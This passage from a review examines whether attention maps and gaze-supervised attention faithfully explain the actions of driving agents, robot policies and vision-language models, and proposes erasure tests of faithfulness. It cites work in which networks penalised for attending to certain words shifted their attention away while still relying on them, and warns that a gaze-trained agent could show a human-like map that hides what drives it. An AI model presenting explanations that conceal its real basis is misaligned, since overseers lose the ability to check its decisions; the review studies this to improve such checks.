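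The second question measures plausibility almost by definition, since people expect an agent to look where they would look. The first is more relevant because it concerns the link between attention and action. If the highlight moves to the car in front and the agent then brakes, viewers will reasonably conclude that it braked for the car. But they would see the same sequence if the agent had braked at that moment for some other reason.

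The third question measures viewers' confidence. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that gaze guidance can improve safety as well as interpretability, but confidence is evidence of safety only if viewers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model was right.

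The survey also can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the driving. The gaze-trained agent brakes at more sensible moments, so people might have ranked its video first even with no map on the screen. Showing the same drive with different agents' maps would have isolated the effect of the map. Another option is forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe in their review, where people see the input and the explanation and predict what the model will do. If viewers predicted braking better with the map than without it, they would at least have learned something about the agent's behaviour.

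Other research with people is less encouraging. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They considered tasks where attention weights agree well with other measures of importance, which should favour the maps, but still concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

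Researchers who study language models have argued about this since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words a network's answer depends on. In most of the networks tested, an LSTM reads the text and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer then weights and sums these vectors, and the network computes its answer from the sum.

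In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient, which shows how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the word. The other was how much the answer changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. For posts about baseball and hockey, it was between 0.05 and 0.14.

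Attention agreed with gradients much more closely in a simpler network where each vector held information about only one word, with an average τ between 0.48 and 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM. This is probably because an LSTM mixes information between words before attention weights them, so a high weight on the vector for "waste" is partly a weight on its neighbours. This matters for agents too, because by the last vision-language layer of a robot policy, the vector for the bowl's patch may contain information from all over the image.

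In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in trained networks. One network had put most of its attention on "waste" when it classified a film review as negative. They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for that review by a median of only 0.006. They argue that since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, highlighting either one is misleading.

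Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but not the second. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand creates a network that nobody trained. The average film review has 179 words, and the network reduces them to a single number, so it's unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. They argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

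"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes first checking whether a network needs attention at all, by fixing all the attention weights to be equal and retraining. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On hospital records of diabetes patients, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Attention weights that make no difference to the answer can't explain it, so the paper dropped the news tasks from its later tests.

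Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. They also trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words, and gave those attention weights to the simple network. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
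|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful even to a different network, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks. These results are good evidence against the claim that attention weights are arbitrary.

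However, the reply is weaker for an agent with supervised attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention weights that a network learned because those weights helped with its task. Gaze supervision also rewards the network for matching human gaze, whether or not that helps. In 2020, Danish Pruthi and colleagues penalised networks for attending to words they weren't supposed to use, and the networks moved their attention away from those words while continuing to use them. Gaze supervision has a better purpose, but it also adds an attention penalty to the loss. An agent that relies on the sidewalk could reduce its penalty in the same way.

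Nobody has settled the dispute. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggested avoiding it by using methods designed to measure how much each part of the input matters. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, called a resolution unlikely any time soon. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), a thesis, explains that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. It treats faithfulness as an open problem for explanations in general, including written ones.

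### Two agents with the same map

Suppose two agents are waiting to turn left. Both have the attention weights from the earlier four-patch example, with 0.64 on the oncoming car and 0.24 on the sidewalk, so their maps are identical and resemble human gaze. The first agent bases its action on the weighted mix, which is mostly information about the car. The second agent's later layers ignore the mix and use only the sidewalk patch's own vector, which a standard transformer also passes on.

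In the training town, the sidewalk looks a certain way whenever it is safe to go, so both agents turn at the same moments. They get the same similarity and entropy scores, and viewers would rank their videos equally.

In a new town, the second agent turns into traffic while its map highlights the car. An investigator would probably conclude that it saw the car and misjudged its speed. The developers might then spend months training it on fast cars, even though the problem is the sidewalk. Zhuang and colleagues' descriptions of their own agent's crashes depend on the same assumption, that the agent was using what its map highlighted.

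Changing the image would distinguish the two agents. The table uses invented action values on AEGIS's scale, from −1 for full brake to 1 for full throttle.

| Image | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Car erased | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Sidewalk erased | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Everything but the car erased | −0.8 | 0.5 |

AEGIS makes the second agent harder to build, because its network seems to pass on only the output of self-attention. But that output has a separate vector for each patch. If there are 256 patches and one of them attends entirely to the sidewalk, the later layers could base the action on that patch's vector alone. If the displayed map averages over all the patches, that patch would add only 1/256, or 0.4%, to the sidewalk's share.

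Zhuang and colleagues stop the gaze penalty after 500 steps. This is an advantage in this respect because, for most of training, the agent gains nothing from an attention map that resembles human gaze if its decisions rely on something else.

Worse, gaze supervision may make a map less faithful than it would be without supervision. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that the agent trained without gaze was basing its decisions on the sidewalk because its map highlighted the sidewalk. If a gaze penalty had moved the map to the car without changing the decision, they would have lost this evidence of a problem. Knights's transformer shows that training can make attention more human-like while keeping a network's output almost constant.

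### The robot's instruction and its movements

The robot policies could more easily resemble the second agent, because the supervised map shows only where the instruction's query attends, and the movement tokens have their own queries. The map might therefore highlight the bowl while the movements depend mostly on the gripper.

Pani and Yang argue that their penalty shapes which features the movement tokens attend to, and that this "ensures" better interpretability. They found that training raised the share of predicted gaze falling within the policy's ten most attended patches from 19% to 51%. This is a large change, but it concerns only the instruction's attention, and they did not report where the movement tokens attended. Pani and colleagues present example maps of the same kind, including one in which the gaze-trained policy attends to the button of the rice cooker.

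The penalty clearly affects the robot's movements. When Pani and Yang replaced gaze with a uniform target, success on LIBERO-Spatial fell to 57.1%, compared with 85.9% for the policy with no penalty. But the penalty could affect movements indirectly, by changing the features they rely on, and the map might still not describe how the policy uses those features.

These maps may not show what matters most to the policy. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 depended far more on seeing the gripper than on seeing the target object. That policy had no gaze training, and a gaze-trained one might depend more on the object. If it doesn't, a map centred on the object would look sensible but leave out most of what the robot was using.

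### How to test faithfulness

A test of faithfulness has to change something and measure the effect on the action. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that other researchers proposed for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For an agent whose action on image *I* is *a*(*I*), they can be written as

comprehensiveness = |a(I) − a(I without the highlighted region)|

sufficiency = |a(I) − a(the highlighted region alone)|

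If the map is faithful, the first number should be large and the second small. In the two-agent example, the first agent gets 1.3 and 0, while the second gets 0 and 1.3.

Almost any change to an image can affect a network, so researchers have to compare erasing a region with erasing an equally large region that gets little attention. The replacement should also look natural, or the agent may react to a strange grey patch instead of the missing car. AEGIS would be unusually easy to test this way because its input consists of labelled images. A researcher could relabel the car's pixels as road in all three input frames. A robot policy like π0 starts from random numbers and may produce different movements from the same image, so it should start from the same numbers for the original and altered images.

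Even a faithful map can fail a test that erases only one object at a time. If two cars are approaching, erasing either one may not change the agent's decision, because it would still wait for the other. Researchers would have to erase the cars both separately and together. The test can run on a sample of recorded frames after the drive, so it doesn't need to be fast.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend grading faithfulness by degree instead of requiring it to be perfect, since any explanation simplifies the model. A map might be reliable for car following and unreliable for left turns, which would still be useful to know. To show that gaze supervision makes agents easier to understand, researchers would also need to run the test on agents trained without gaze and find that their maps are less faithful.

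None of the three studies that make the strongest claims about interpretability compared the effect of changing attended regions with the effect of changing unattended ones. Zhuang and colleagues compared maps and surveyed viewers. Pani and Yang blanked out a whole camera, and Pani and colleagues moved objects and added distractors, but both measured only how often the robot succeeded.

Biswas and colleagues came closest to explaining an agent's decisions with their red-light agent, because they directly measured how blurring affected its output. Their results also show that an agent's attention doesn't have to look human to be easier to understand. Their most useful finding was that the agent relied on the base of the traffic light.

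In other experiments, what a model attended to differed from what it relied on. The attention weights of Selvaraju and colleagues' network were a poor guide to which regions affected its answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze-trained Atari agents still did worse when the screen showed their previous action. This should have made no difference if the agents had relied only on the places where people look.

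### Reasoning that points to the image

An agent could also explain itself by writing out its reasoning and pointing to the evidence. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, trained a vision-language model to do this. They recorded 58 people's gaze over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded images. A larger model then used the fixations to write worked examples that paired each reasoning step with coordinates in the image. The smaller model learned from these examples and received no gaze data afterwards.

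Sarch and colleagues varied how closely the examples had to follow the fixations. They scored the match with gaze in bits per fixation, where one bit means that the model's points gave the places people looked about twice the probability that a uniform guess would. Predicting half of people's fixations from the other half scored 1.97 bits.

| Examples used for training | Accuracy | Match with gaze |
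|---|---|---|
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, taken from the wrong trial | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Steps only for selected fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Fixations as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |

The model whose attention matched human gaze most closely had one of the lowest accuracies, and shuffling the fixations removed the match without affecting accuracy. So whether a model looks where people look is largely separate here from whether it answers correctly. People look back at things they have forgotten and check things they then reject, and a model that has to explain every such look tends to repeat itself.

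Sarch and colleagues then trained the last two models further by reinforcement learning, without gaze. Both reached 68.8% accuracy, but the one that had learned from gaze gave better explanations. In 74.9% of sampled steps, it described the image correctly and pointed at or near the right thing, compared with 70.5% for the other model. An AI model made these judgements, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it 84% and 86% of the time.

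This is a better result for interpretability than a high similarity score, because a reader can follow the coordinates and check whether the statement is true. But a statement can be true of the image without contributing to the answer. The model might correctly describe a bar in a chart but get its answer from a number printed elsewhere. Sarch and colleagues' measure of gaze doesn't include the model's internal attention, though a few of their pictures show attention falling near the coordinates as the model writes them. They did not alter the places the model pointed to. A simple first test would be to change the height of the bar and check whether the answer changes.

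Plausible written explanations may be more faithful on average. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility, as judged by GPT-4o, and faithfulness on two sets of questions, but urges caution because the sample was small. Larger models tended to write better explanations, which may account for some of the correlation. Expecting the same correlation in a model trained specifically to look plausible would be risky, since that training can improve plausibility without improving faithfulness.
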